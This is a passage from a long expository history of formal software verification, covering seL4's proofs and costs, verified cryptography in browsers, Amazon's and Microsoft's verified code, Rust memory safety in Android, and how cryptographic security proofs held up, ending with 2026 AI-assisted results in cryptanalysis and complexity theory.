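seL4 lost very little speed to verification, unlike the UCLA kernel. Microkernels are usually compared by how long they take to pass a short message, since programs running on them do almost everything by sending messages. On the same 532 MHz processor, the verified seL4 took 227 cycles, and OKL4, a commercial relative without a proof, took 206. The fastest unverified version of seL4 took 188. The proof exposed errors in the fast path for messages, and the extra checks needed to fix them temporarily raised the time from 224 cycles to 259.

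The effect on worst-case response time was greater, because a kernel that mostly ignores interrupts can delay its response to an urgent one. After several redesigns, the team could guarantee a response within about half a millisecond, while makers of simpler real-time systems claim a few microseconds. Adding more points at which the kernel accepts interrupts would reduce the delay, but each would require new invariants.

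### Which assumptions later proofs removed

The 2009 paper, *seL4*, assumes without proof that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware are correct. Over the next few years the team replaced some of these assumptions with proofs and also proved security properties of the kernel.

| Part | 2009 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler and linker | Assumed correct | Mostly replaced by a check of the machine code |
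| Access control | Proved for a separate model | Proved for the C code |
| Secrecy between programs | Not proved | Proved for the C code, except for timing |
| Assembly code, start-up code, cache management | Assumed correct | Assumed correct |
| Hardware | Assumed correct | Assumed correct |

The team first tried to remove the compiler assumption by compiling seL4 with CompCert, a verified compiler, but the verified kernel crashed. The fault was in seL4's instructions to the linker, the tool that joins compiled pieces into one program. Those instructions relied on particular behavior of the old compiler. CompCert's guarantee also covers only code that follows the C standard, and kernel developers deliberately break the standard in places. For example, seL4 converts ordinary numbers into memory addresses.

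They then proved, function by function, that the machine instructions produced by GCC, the usual compiler, did what the C code meant. With moderate optimisation, this worked for all the originally verified functions except those that control the hardware directly. It did not yet cover the fast path for messages. With full optimisation, the check succeeded for only 214 of 266 functions, but the moderately optimised code needed 15 to 38% more cycles for common calls. Users now had to trust the much simpler checking tool instead of the compiler.

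Access control took far less effort to prove. The team showed that a program cannot gain more authority than the system's policy allows, or change anything it has no permission to change. The proof took only 7.4 person-months because they worked with the abstract specification and used refinement to extend the result to the C code. They estimated that proving it directly for the code would have taken at least ten times as long.

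Secrecy was harder to prove because refinement does not preserve it. In the toy example, the specification allows the scheduler to run either A or B. A scheduler that ran A whenever a secret bit was 1, and B whenever it was 0, would obey the specification but reveal the secret to anyone who could see which program ran. The team had to remove every such choice that users could observe, and had to repair the existing proofs, which together took 18.5 person-months. The whole secrecy proof took 40.7 person-months. The proof applies only if the system's builder follows certain restrictions, such as turning off all interrupts except the timer.

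### Timing leaks and multiple processors

Programs can also leak information through timing. Suppose two programs take turns on a processor and share its cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. One fills the cache with its own data, waits for the other to run, and then measures how long it takes to read the data back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the other program used, and this may depend on a secret key.

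The seL4 proofs do not rule out timing leaks, because their model of the machine includes neither time nor the contents of caches. Klein and colleagues acknowledged in 2014 that the kernel had known leaks of this kind. In 2018 the Spectre and Meltdown attacks used timing measurements to read data that processors were supposed to keep from a program, so the proofs' assumption about hardware was false for many common chips. In 2019 members of the seL4 group published a defence that clears some caches when the processor switches between programs and divides others between them. The defence needs hardware support, and proving that it works requires a model of the machine that includes time.

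The original proof also covers only a single processor core. With several cores, another core may change the kernel's data between any two instructions, so the proof has to consider every possible interleaving. By 2013 the group had an experimental multicore version and a formal argument that large parts of the original proof carried over to it, but the standard multicore version still had no complete proof in 2025. Such a proof is possible in principle, since researchers at Yale proved the correctness of a concurrent kernel called CertiKOS in 2016.

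This gap matters a great deal for ordinary computers, since even cheap phones have several cores. Users have to either run seL4 on one core or use a version without the proof.

### Keeping the proofs up to date

The seL4 team, like the builders of the A1 systems, has to redo part of its proof when the design changes, but a machine now checks the proof after each change and shows which parts have broken. The 2014 paper records how much effort various changes took.

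| Change | Work to repair or extend the proof |
|---|---|
| A small local optimisation that took one day to write | 2 to 3 days |
| A new call that combines existing ones, also one day to write | Under a quarter of a person-month |
| A fast path for messages, 287 lines long | 5 person-months |
| A redesigned scheduler queue | 9 person-months |
| A new kind of capability, under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |
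| Interrupts, page tables and separate address spaces | 1.5 to 2 person-years |

The number of lines changed is a poor guide to the effort of verifying a change. The new capability took a lot of work because the kernel creates and deletes it during message passing, and the old invariants assumed that message passing did not create or delete capabilities. The team had to change the invariants that no longer held and prove them again for the whole kernel.

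According to the 2014 paper, however, the team had not needed to fix any implementation bugs in the verified code since completing the proof. OpenBSD's developers, by contrast, were still fixing flaws in their old code years after its release.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that the proofs had grown to over 600,000 lines by 2017, for a kernel of about 10,000 lines. The additions include the security proofs and extensions to cover new features and more processors.

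### Proof size and the square of the specification

The group measured its own proofs to predict the cost of future projects. In *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (2015), Matichuk, Murray and colleagues found that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves, measured by the number of distinct definitions the statement depends on. They analysed 15,018 theorems from seL4 and a public archive of Isabelle proofs, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*.

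Heiser finds this intuitive. To prove that a piece of code preserves an invariant, one has to consider all the data the invariant depends on and all the other code that can change that data. If a system doubles in size, both double, so there are four times as many combinations to check.

The group also found that effort grows in proportion to proof size. Together these results suggest that a specification ten times as large as seL4's would need 100 times as much work, or about 1,100 person-years instead of 11. No company is likely to pay for that much work on one product. If the system could be split into ten equal, independent parts, each would need a hundredth of the work, so all ten together would need a tenth, plus whatever it takes to prove that they fit together. The parts of seL4 depend on one another too much for this, but Klein expects application software to be easier to divide.

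The evidence for the quadratic formula is mixed. The curve fits well only after the researchers discount definitions that a theorem mentions but its proof never uses, and it can be much steeper for one project than for another. A later study of about 200 entries in the Isabelle archive found a good fit in only about 50, although proofs about software were among those that fit best. Heiser's figures for whole kernels are also mixed. SeKVM, a verified layer for running virtual machines, has a specification about a third as long as seL4's and a proof about a seventh as long, roughly as the formula predicts. CertiKOS has a shorter specification than SeKVM but four times as much proof.

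These figures also come from proofs that people wrote with a proof assistant. Fully automatic provers need less human work when they succeed, but Heiser doubted in 2025 that they would soon handle anything as complex as seL4. Researchers have since used seL4's theorems to test AI systems that write proofs.

### The helicopter trials

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested the kernel in its HACMS programme, which began in 2012 and aimed to protect military vehicles from hackers. One of the vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Its mission computer had to run existing software that nobody was going to verify, including Linux.

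The engineers ran this software in virtual machines on top of seL4 and kept critical functions such as flight planning separate. They gave the Linux side no capabilities for anything that could endanger the aircraft. A hired team of attackers had already broken into the original versions of the programme's vehicles. For the new version, the attackers started with full administrator control of Linux, as if an earlier break-in had succeeded. They could not get out of the virtual machine or disturb the rest of the system, and the helicopter completed its test flights.

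Klein and colleagues say that this failed attack proves little, as Anderson's panel had said of failed attacks by tiger teams. But the trial did test things that the proof only assumed, including the hardware and how the engineers had set up the system.

The trial also shows how verifying a small amount of code can protect a large system. Klein describes another example, a device that connects one terminal to either of two secret networks and must never pass data between them. The device handles network traffic with Linux, which adds about a million lines of code. When the user switches networks, a manager program destroys that copy of Linux, clears the network cards and starts a fresh copy. Flaws in Linux therefore can't link the networks. Only seL4 and the manager, which is about 2,000 lines of C, have to be correct, although in Klein's account the team had not yet verified the manager.

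### Why ordinary kernels stayed

seL4 has gone into space and into autonomous aircraft, and the Chinese carmaker NIO has built part of its vehicles' operating system on it. These products mostly have a fixed purpose and a builder who controls all the software. On desktop computers, phones and servers, Linux, Windows and Apple's systems remained in place.

The main reason is that seL4 does much less than they do. It has no file system, network software or graphics, and few drivers, so anyone who builds a product on it has to supply them. The easiest way is to run Linux as a guest, which the seL4 white paper describes as one of the kernel's uses. seL4 then keeps a break-in to the guest from spreading to other parts of the machine. But if a user's email, passwords and documents are all inside the same guest, an attacker who takes it over gets them all. To prevent this, someone has to divide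 the software into parts and decide what each may do, as the helicopter's engineers did.

Verifying Linux was not a realistic alternative. Klein thought it infeasible to prove full correctness for systems with millions of lines of code, even well-structured ones, and concluded that the method did not suit casual software development. Ordinary kernels also change every day and have to support thousands of devices.

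Even buyers of high-security systems had little reason to insist on a proof about code. In a 2014 white paper, *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, Potts, Bourquin and colleagues noted that the highest level of the Common Criteria required proof only down to a detailed design. Sellers also used the phrase "formally verified" for much weaker checks, so customers had trouble telling what they were getting. Potts and colleagues argued that cost was "no longer a barrier to security" and that the highest certification level should demand proofs like seL4's. Half of them worked for General Dynamics, which planned to sell products based on seL4, and the other half had helped to verify the kernel.

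General Dynamics had already sold microkernels on a large scale. According to the same white paper, more than two billion phones and other devices contained kernels based on the group's earlier research, and none of those kernels had verified code.

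## Guarantees that reached ordinary software, 2005 to 2026

A company that wants seL4's protection has to build its product around the kernel. Verified cryptographic code is much easier to adopt. A web browser has a few dozen functions that encrypt data, compute hashes or agree on keys, and a published standard defines the correct output of each one. A developer can replace one of them with a verified version without changing the rest of the browser. Verified code reached ordinary web users this way, in Firefox in 2017 and in Chrome in 2018.

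### Proofs about arithmetic in browsers

Many secure connections begin with Curve25519, a method that lets two computers agree on a secret key while others listen. It multiplies 255-bit numbers modulo the prime 2^255 − 19, but processors work on 64 bits at a time, so programmers often split each number into five 51-bit pieces. They multiply every piece of one number by every piece of the other and add the products that belong in the same position.

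A product that belongs past the top position moves to the bottom and grows by a factor of 19, because 2^255 leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by the prime. The lowest position therefore receives one ordinary product and four that are 19 times larger. Each product is below 2^102, so the sum is below:

(1 + 4 × 19) × 2^102 = 77 × 2^102 < 2^109

That fits in the 128 bits available. The code then carries the excess from each piece into the next. If it carries too late, a later sum can overflow, as the sum in the faulty midpoint line did. Such an error may affect so few inputs that random tests never try one. In 2012 researchers published an attack that used an arithmetic error in OpenSSL to recover a server's private key.

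Fiat-Crypto, a tool from MIT, generates code for cryptographic arithmetic. Its developers wrote the general method once in the proof assistant Rocq and proved it correct. Given a prime and a word size, the tool produces C code and a proof that no intermediate value overflows and that the result is correct. The MIT group used it for 80 primes without writing a new proof for each. Google put the output into BoringSSL, the library that encrypts Chrome's connections, where it replaced handwritten arithmetic at about the same speed. The proof covers the arithmetic but not the code around it.

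HACL* covers whole cryptographic algorithms. It came from Project Everest, which Microsoft Research started in 2016 with the French institute INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University. The team wrote programs in F*, a language that combines code with proofs, and used a tool to translate them into C. The proofs show that the code is memory-safe and computes what each algorithm's standard defines.

HACL* also rules out simple timing leaks. It gives secret numbers their own type, and F* rejects any program that divides them, branches on them or uses them as array indexes, because the time these operations take can depend on the secret. This does not stop attacks like Spectre, which exploit the way processors execute instructions before knowing whether they are needed.

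*Project Everest*, a 2026 retrospective by Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues, reports that 212,000 lines of F* produce 101,000 lines of C, or about two to one. seL4 needed about 22 handwritten lines of proof for each verified line of C. The comparison overstates HACL*'s advantage, because the tool generates several versions of the same algorithm from one source. But much of the advantage is real, because an automatic solver called Z3 found most of the proof steps, so people did not have to write them. The drawback is that users have to trust Z3 and all of F*, which has no small kernel like those of Isabelle or Lean.

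### What Mozilla required

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, required more than proofs before it would accept the code. *Shipping (some) HACL*, an engineer's account, lists the other conditions. The new code had to be at least as fast as the old and run on every platform the library supported. Reviewers had to be able to read and change it, and Mozilla's servers had to repeat the verification after every change.

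Mozilla (2017) measured 19,500 Curve25519 operations a second with the verified code and 15,100 with the code it replaced, a gain of 29%. Making the code readable was harder and took longer, because the first generated C was poor. The Everest team had to improve its translator, even making it add parentheses that C does not require, to help people read the code.

Firefox's library now takes about 17 algorithms from HACL*. The Linux kernel uses Everest's Curve25519 code in WireGuard, which creates private networks. Python adopted much of HACL* after a 2022 vulnerability in its code for the SHA-3 hash function, where an integer overflow led to a buffer overflow. These projects could copy a handful of files instead of adding an entire library. The team still had to revise its proofs for Python, because the proofs had assumed that a program never runs out of memory.

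Some verified algorithms took much more work to make fast. Everest's first assembly version of AES-GCM, which protects most web traffic, was 6.5 times slower than OpenSSL's. The team then verified OpenSSL's own design, which works on six blocks at once and interleaves two calculations to keep the processor busy. One researcher spent two days convinced that a corner case was wrong before proving it was right. The verified version matched or beat OpenSSL's speed.

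Microsoft also used Everest's tools on code with no published standard. Its Azure cloud has to read network messages that an attacker may have written, and mistakes in the code that reads them are a common source of vulnerabilities. The developers worked out the formats of more than a hundred kinds of message by reading and testing the existing code. A tool called EverParse then generated 30,000 lines of verified C from about 5,000 lines describing these formats. The product team allowed the new code to reduce throughput by at most 2%, and it stayed below that limit. According to Ahman and colleagues, the code has run for five years without incident.

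### Proofs at Amazon

In 2011 Amazon's cloud engineers began describing the designs of some of their systems in TLA+, a mathematical language for systems in which many things happen at once. A *model checker* then explores every state that a small version of the design, with perhaps three servers, can reach and reports any sequence of steps that breaks a stated rule. It found a bug in the database DynamoDB that took at least 35 steps to produce and that design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed. Engineers could learn the method in two or three weeks. Like the A1 proofs, these checks cover only the design, not the code, and they may miss errors that appear only in larger configurations.

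Amazon later verified code as well. Its authorization engine decides whether to allow each request to its cloud, about a billion times a second. Over four years, engineers wrote a replacement in Dafny, a language with automatic proof tools, and compiled it to Java. Customers depended on the old engine's exact behaviour, so the specification had to match it. The engineers checked this by comparing the two engines on 10^15 real requests before switching in 2024. The new engine was three times as fast as the old one.

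Another Amazon service adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can work out one person's data from them. Lean's developers report that the service's verified noise generator, SampCert, is more than twice as fast as a common unverified library on one standard task. This may be partly because proofs make optimisation less risky. Amazon's engineers found they could try changes they would otherwise have considered too dangerous, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*.

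Amazon also runs this software itself, so failures cost it money directly. It therefore has a stronger reason to pay for proofs than the software sellers Ross Anderson described.

### Why CompCert and miTLS had fewer users

Xavier Leroy's group at INRIA began work on CompCert, a verified C compiler, in 2005. Its main theorem, which resembles seL4's refinement result, is that the compiled program does only what the C source allows. The proof took about six person-years. Leroy reported in 2009 that programs compiled with CompCert ran about 12% slower than those compiled with GCC, the usual free compiler, at a normal level of optimisation. Each optimisation needs its own proof, and CompCert has fewer optimisations than GCC.

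Few programmers notice compiler bugs, so most had little reason to accept the slower programs produced by CompCert, a verified compiler. Makers of aircraft and nuclear equipment had more to gain. They often turned optimisation off so that inspectors could match the machine code to the source, and CompCert's output was faster than unoptimised code. The German engine maker MTU used CompCert for the controls of emergency generators at nuclear plants.

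miTLS is a verified implementation of TLS. The usual explanation for its limited use, which *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* repeats, is that programs call it in a different way from OpenSSL, so developers would have to rewrite their applications to switch. That is a real obstacle, but it is only part of the story. Microsoft and INRIA built the first version as a reference for studying the protocol and never meant anyone to deploy it. Everest's second version produced C code, and Microsoft used it from about 2018 in early versions of its software for QUIC, a newer protocol that builds on TLS. Microsoft switched when Schannel, the TLS library already in Windows, supported TLS 1.3.

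By then the team had verified the part of miTLS that encrypts messages but not the *handshake*, in which the two sides choose keys. Verifying the handshake required expertise in the standard, the C code, the proof tools and cryptography, and nobody on the team had all four. The pandemic also ended the regular meetings, and some members moved to the Azure work. The verification of Bert13, a later implementation in Rust, combines several tools to cover the handshake too.

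| Software | What the proof covers | Who paid | What it replaced | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat-Crypto | Arithmetic modulo a prime | Mostly research grants | Handwritten arithmetic in BoringSSL | About the same |
| HACL* | Whole cryptographic algorithms | Microsoft and research institutes | Single functions in Firefox, Python and others | Same or faster |
| EverParse | Code that reads messages | Microsoft | Handwritten code in Windows and Azure | Less than 2% slower, sometimes faster |
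| Authorization engine | Agreement with a specification of the old engine | Amazon | The old engine | Three times as fast |
| CompCert | Translation from C to assembly | Mostly French public research | GCC, for a few safety-critical products | Output about 12% slower |
| miTLS, second version | Message encryption but not the handshake | Microsoft and research institutes | Nothing permanently | A related QUIC system reached 79% of an unverified rival's throughput |

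### Searching verified software for bugs

Two studies tested whether such proofs hold up in practice. Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah (2011) wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

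CompCert had errors too, but only outside its proof. Some were in the unverified front end, which reads the source and works out its types. Another came from the model of the PowerPC processor, which did not limit the size of a number in one instruction field. CompCert sometimes produced a number too large for the field, and the next tool in the chain rejected it. After the developers fixed the reported bugs, Csmith tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code. It had found errors in the optimising stages of every other compiler it tested.

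Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington (2017) examined three verified distributed systems, which keep several computers in agreement when some of them fail. They reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs:

- 11 in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system
- 3 in the specifications
- 2 in the verification tools.

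Fonseca's group found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, but the unverified code used a network protocol that can. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers, so the proofs did not make the systems reliable on their own, but they did narrow the search for bugs. The group built a testing toolkit for the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

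Similarly, Everest's developers found six bugs in the translation from F* to C that their other checks had missed. One involved an average much like Bloch's. In F*, adding 1 to the 8-bit number 255 gives 0, and half of that is 0, but C first converts both numbers to a larger type, so the same calculation gives 128. The developers have also found 26 errors in F* that could have let it accept a false proof, mostly in odd cases that ordinary programs do not trigger.

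### How Rust excludes memory errors

The cheapest guarantee to spread widely came from a programming language. Java and other older memory-safe languages look for unused memory while the program runs, which takes time and can cause pauses. That makes them a poor fit for kernels and device drivers, so programmers kept using C and C++. Rust, which reached its first stable version in 2015, instead has the compiler work out when to free memory. It relies on three rules:

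1. Each value has one owner, and the program frees the value when its owner goes out of use.
2. Other code may borrow the value, but there can be either several readers or a single writer, never both at once.
3. No borrower may keep using a value after the program has freed it.

This short program breaks the second rule:

```
let mut v = vec![10, 20, 30];
let first = &v[0];
v.push(40);
println!("{}", first);
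```

The second line borrows the first item for reading. The third adds an item, which may force the program to move the whole list to a larger space and free the old one. `first` would then point to freed memory, which might hold a password or something an attacker put there. A C++ compiler accepts the equivalent program, but Rust's compiler rejects this one because `push` has to write to the list while `first` is still reading from it.

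Rust checks positions in a list while the program runs. The faulty midpoint line still compiles in Rust and can still give a wrong position, but the program then stops instead of reading memory outside the list.

Researchers have proved that the core of these rules guarantees memory safety, though nobody has verified the compiler. Programmers can also mark blocks of code as "unsafe", for example to control hardware, and must then check for themselves that those blocks follow the rules.

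### Memory errors in Android

Around 2019, Android's developers began to shift new work from C and C++ to memory-safe languages. They left most of the old code in place.

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2024 | 36, projected from 27 by September | 24% |
| 2025 | No count given | Below 20% |

The 2019 count comes from The Hacker News (2025). The 2024 count and the first two shares come from Google (2024), and the latest share comes from *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

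The total fell quickly even though most of the code was still in unsafe languages. Google's explanation is that people keep finding and fixing old flaws, so most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. If a flaw lasts 2.5 years on average and the number left falls exponentially, after five years the density has fallen by a factor of e^(5/2.5), or about 7.4. A larger study of open-source projects found longer lifetimes, which give a factor of 3.4. Either way, once developers stop adding memory errors, ordinary patching gradually removes the old ones. The studies of OpenBSD and Firefox had found no steady improvement in new code, but Android's developers did improve theirs by adding fewer memory errors.

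Google estimates that its C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. It had found only one in five million lines of Rust, in unsafe code, and fixed it before release. A single flaw is too few for a precise estimate, but even the top of a 95% confidence interval, about 5.6 flaws, would put Rust's density some 900 times lower. The comparison favours Rust somewhat, because people have had many more years to find flaws in the older code.

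Rust also seemed to save time. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that developers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Google did not assign the languages at random, so easier tasks may explain part of the difference. But there is no sign that Rust slowed Android's developers down, whereas seL4's proof had taken several times as much work as its code.

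### Errors that memory safety does not prevent

A compiler that checks memory safety does not check whether a program does what it is meant to do. If a programmer forgets to require a password, or lets every customer read every other customer's files, the Rust compiler will still accept the program. The Equifax attackers got in through a flaw in Struts, a web framework written in Java, which is also memory-safe. The flaw let them put commands in part of a web request, and Struts ran them.

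The Android figures also fit this objection. The 223 memory errors in 2019 were 76% of all flaws, which leaves about 70 of other kinds. The 36 in 2024 were 24%, which leaves about 114. The whole improvement therefore came from memory errors, while other flaws increased. Android had grown in the meantime, so this increase does not mean that its code was being written less carefully.

Google argues that memory errors are usually more severe than other vulnerabilities, easier to reach over a network and more likely to attract attackers, who can also use them to get round other defences. Guaranteeing memory safety therefore removes more risk than a count of the errors suggests. This partial guarantee works because memory safety means the same thing in every program, so a language designer can specify it once for everybody. By contrast, the people who run a service have to specify which customers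 may read which files.

Unsafe blocks, which make up about 4% of Android's Rust code, are another gap in Rust's guarantees. Google has found them less error-prone than C or C++. But Lean's developers say unsafe code accounts for about two-thirds of vulnerabilities across all published Rust software.

### Proofs about Rust programs

Memory safety can also make fuller proofs easier. A proof about C code has to show that each write does not change unrelated data, which was one reason for seL4's many invariants. The Rust compiler already checks this for safe Rust. The tool Aeneas uses this to translate Rust into mathematical functions in Lean. For instance, a Rust function that adds 1 to a stored number becomes a Lean function that takes a number and returns the next one, with no memory to reason about.

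In the largest use of this method so far, Microsoft is rewriting SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, from C into Rust and using Aeneas and Lean to prove that the new code computes the right results. Its engineers write normal Rust, including versions tuned for particular processors, and the verifiers adapt the proofs when the code changes. "We are verifying code faster than we can write it," says Son Ho, who works on the project. The rewrite should have little effect on speed if SymCrypt resembles HACL*, since early tests of a Rust version of HACL* found that the extra run-time checks slowed it only slightly.

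Aeneas handles only safe Rust. A team at Google is building a tool for unsafe Rust. Programmers using it state in Lean what each unsafe block requires and guarantees, then prove that the surrounding code meets those conditions.

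## How cryptographic proofs and assumptions have held up, 2004 to 2026

The proofs about HACL* show that its code computes what each cryptographic standard defines, but not that the standards themselves keep anything secret. For secrecy, users depend on reductions, which are proofs that any successful attack on a scheme could be turned into a solution to a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. By 2004, a new scheme without such a proof looked suspicious, and two mathematicians thought trust in these proofs had gone too far.

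### The dispute over "provable security"

Neal Koblitz, one of the two inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes of the University of Waterloo circulated *Another Look at "Provable Security"* in 2004. They worked through several well-known results, including one about OAEP. They argued that these theorems depend on an unproved assumption and on one definition of an attack, so they don't provide the certainty that the word "proof" suggests. The papers presenting the proofs were also so technical that few people checked them. They preferred the term security "arguments" and thought that judging a scheme was as much an art as a science.

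Oded Goldreich, who helped write the 1998 critique of random oracles, replied in 2006 with the essay *On Post-Modern Cryptography*. He wrote that it felt ridiculous to have to answer such a claim. He defended the practice of defining security exactly and proving it from explicit assumptions, and he saw mistaken or misused proofs as a reason to do this more carefully.

Both sides accepted that the theorems were conditional, so they disagreed less about the facts than their tone suggests. Koblitz and Menezes's strongest arguments were about the numbers in the theorems.

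### What a loose bound guarantees

One way to sign a message with RSA is to hash it to a number below the modulus n and apply the private key. In Bellare and Rogaway's proof for this scheme, a wrapper program runs the forger and hides the RSA problem it has to solve in the answer to one of the forger's hash queries. It gets the solution only if the forger forges a signature on the message in that query. If the forger makes 2^40 queries, the wrapper picks the right one about once in 2^40 runs, so its chance of solving the RSA problem is about 2^40 times smaller than the forger's chance of forging a signature.

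Suppose that solving the RSA problem takes 2^80 steps. A forger that needs T steps gives a solver that needs about 2^40 × T. The theorem therefore rules out a forger only if:

2^40 × T < 2^80, and so T < 2^40

At a billion steps a second, 2^80 steps take 38 million years, while 2^40 take 18 minutes. To restore the original guarantee, the designer needs an RSA problem that takes 2^120 steps. That means replacing a 1,024-bit n with one of 2,048 to 3,072 bits, which makes signing many times slower. Designers often cited the theorem and kept the shorter key. In a 2006 sequel, Koblitz and Menezes put realistic settings into the bound for a well-known random-number generator. The bound gave no useful guarantee at those settings, because it covered only attackers with a negative running time.

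A loose bound does not mean that an attack exists. In 2003 Jonathan Katz and Nan Wang showed that the loss almost disappears if the signer adds a single bit to each message before hashing it. One bit is unlikely to make signatures billions of times harder to forge, and nobody has found an attack on the original scheme that exploits the loose bound.

In other cases the loss in the proof corresponds to a real attack. Sanjit Chatterjee, Menezes and Palash Sarkar gave an example in 2011 using message authentication codes. Suppose 2^20 people, about a million, each have their own 80-bit key and all authenticate the same message. An attacker who computes the code for that message under random keys will match somebody's after about 2^60 tries instead of 2^80. This speeds up the attack by a factor equal to the number of users, which is the same factor lost in the proof for many users. An engineer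 can't tell from a loose bound alone whether the scheme is weak or the proof is crude.

### OCB2: a mistake in the proof

OCB2 encrypts and authenticates a message in one pass, which makes it fast. Rogaway published it with a security proof in 2004, and ISO made it an international standard in 2009. In October 2018, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu of NEC showed that an attacker who obtains the encryption of one chosen two-block message can forge another message that the receiver will accept. Within weeks, other cryptographers extended the attack to decrypt messages.

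OCB2 combines each block with a secret mask before putting it through a cipher such as AES. For every block except the last, it applies the mask again afterwards. The proof required that the same mask never be used in both ways. But in a one-block message the first block is also the last, so its mask is applied only once, whereas in a two-block message it is applied twice. An attacker could therefore violate the proof's condition by encrypting a two-block message and then submitting a one-block forgery.

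Treating the last block like the others repairs OCB2. The versions before and after it did not have the flaw, which experts had missed for 14 years. A proof assistant would have rejected the proof until someone showed that the condition on masks always held.

### WPA2: a step outside the model

WPA2 has protected most Wi-Fi networks since the mid-2000s. A phone and an access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key, and in 2005 researchers at Stanford proved that this exchange keeps the key secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed how an attacker could still read traffic protected by WPA2.

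The phone installs the key when it receives the third message, and sets a packet counter to its starting value. It encrypts each packet by combining it, by exclusive-or, with a stream of bits computed from the key and the counter. If the access point doesn't receive the fourth message, it sends the third again. Many devices then installed the same key a second time and reset the counter. By blocking the fourth message, an attacker could make a device encrypt two packets, P₁ and P₂, with the same stream S:

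C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ S) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

"A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS" proved in 2005 that the handshake in WPA2, a Wi-Fi security protocol, keeps the key secret. In 2017, "Key Reinstallation Attacks: Forcing Nonce Reuse in WPA2" showed that an attacker can make a device reinstall a key it already uses. The device then resets its packet counter and can encrypt two packets with the same keystream, so anyone who can guess the contents of one packet can read the other. The 2005 theorem is still true, because the attacker never learns the key. Its model covered how the two sides agree on a key but not how a device installs it. Manufacturers fixed the problem with a patch that stops a device from reinstalling a key it already uses.

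### SIKE: a false assumption

SIKE was a candidate for *post-quantum cryptography*, which is meant to resist large quantum computers that would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Each SIKE user has a secret map, called an isogeny, between two elliptic curves, and publishes where it sends certain points. The security proof assumed that finding the map is hard even with this information.

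In July 2022, the same month NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven used those extra points to find the map. Their program, which relied on a 1997 theorem about curves, broke the smallest proposed version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. *Beyond LWE* (2026), a survey of post-quantum assumptions, describes the attacks as polynomial-time, so moderately longer keys would not have made the scheme secure.

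The reduction was correct, but it gave no assurance of security once the problem turned out to be easy. Cryptographers had studied this problem for only 11 years, whereas mathematicians had worked on factoring for centuries.

### TLS 1.3

Engineers developed the early versions of TLS much like patched software, publishing each version and then repairing the parts that researchers broke. When the internet's standards body started work on TLS 1.3 in 2014, it invited cryptographers to analyse the drafts before release.

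Benjamin Dowling and colleagues wrote reductions for two of the early drafts. Cas Cremers and colleagues modelled a later draft in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks across any number of simultaneous connections. They found that a proposed way for users to identify themselves partway through a connection would let an attacker impersonate them, and the designers changed it. The designers also used separate keys for setting up the connection and for sending data, so that cryptographers could analyse each stage separately. The designers dropped CBC and the RSA encryption that Bleichenbacher had attacked.

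The final version of TLS 1.3 came out in August 2018, and researchers have since found far fewer flaws in it than in its predecessors. In 2019, Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found a case that the proofs had left out. If two devices share a key in advance and each can act as either client or server, an attacker can reflect a device's messages back to it, so that it ends up talking to itself. The first proofs also gave loose security bounds at the scale of the whole internet. Two groups published tighter proofs of the same protocol in 2020 and 2021, but these required stronger assumptions.

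Proof worked well here partly because it was done while the design was still a draft and easy to change. OAEP and OCB2 were already in standards when people found the mistakes in their proofs.

### AI and the hardness assumptions in 2026

In 2026 AI systems began to find attacks that cryptographers had missed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two found with Claude Mythos Preview. One took a few hours on one server to recover working signing keys for HAWK-256, a reduced version of a signature scheme that NIST was considering. The other improved the best attack on a version of AES with 7 of its 10 rounds, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). It requires 2^105 (about 4 × 10^31) chosen messages, so it is not a practical threat. Attacks like the one on AES are harder to check than the HAWK attack, where anyone can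 run the code and see whether the keys work. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that even with a Lean proof, experts often have to confirm that the theorem states the right thing.

The *3SUM* problem is to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. *All-pairs shortest paths* (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³. Many researchers believed that no method could improve on these exponents. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams) refuted both hypotheses. Claude discovered the algorithm and checked the main results in Lean, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the algorithm.

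Later that month OpenAI refuted the *exponential time hypothesis* (ETH), and Anthropic posted its own refutation. The hypothesis held that the work needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of whether true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of simple conditions, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that a simpler refutation appeared within a month.

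| Problem | Expected cost | New algorithm | Where the gain begins |
|---|---|---|---|
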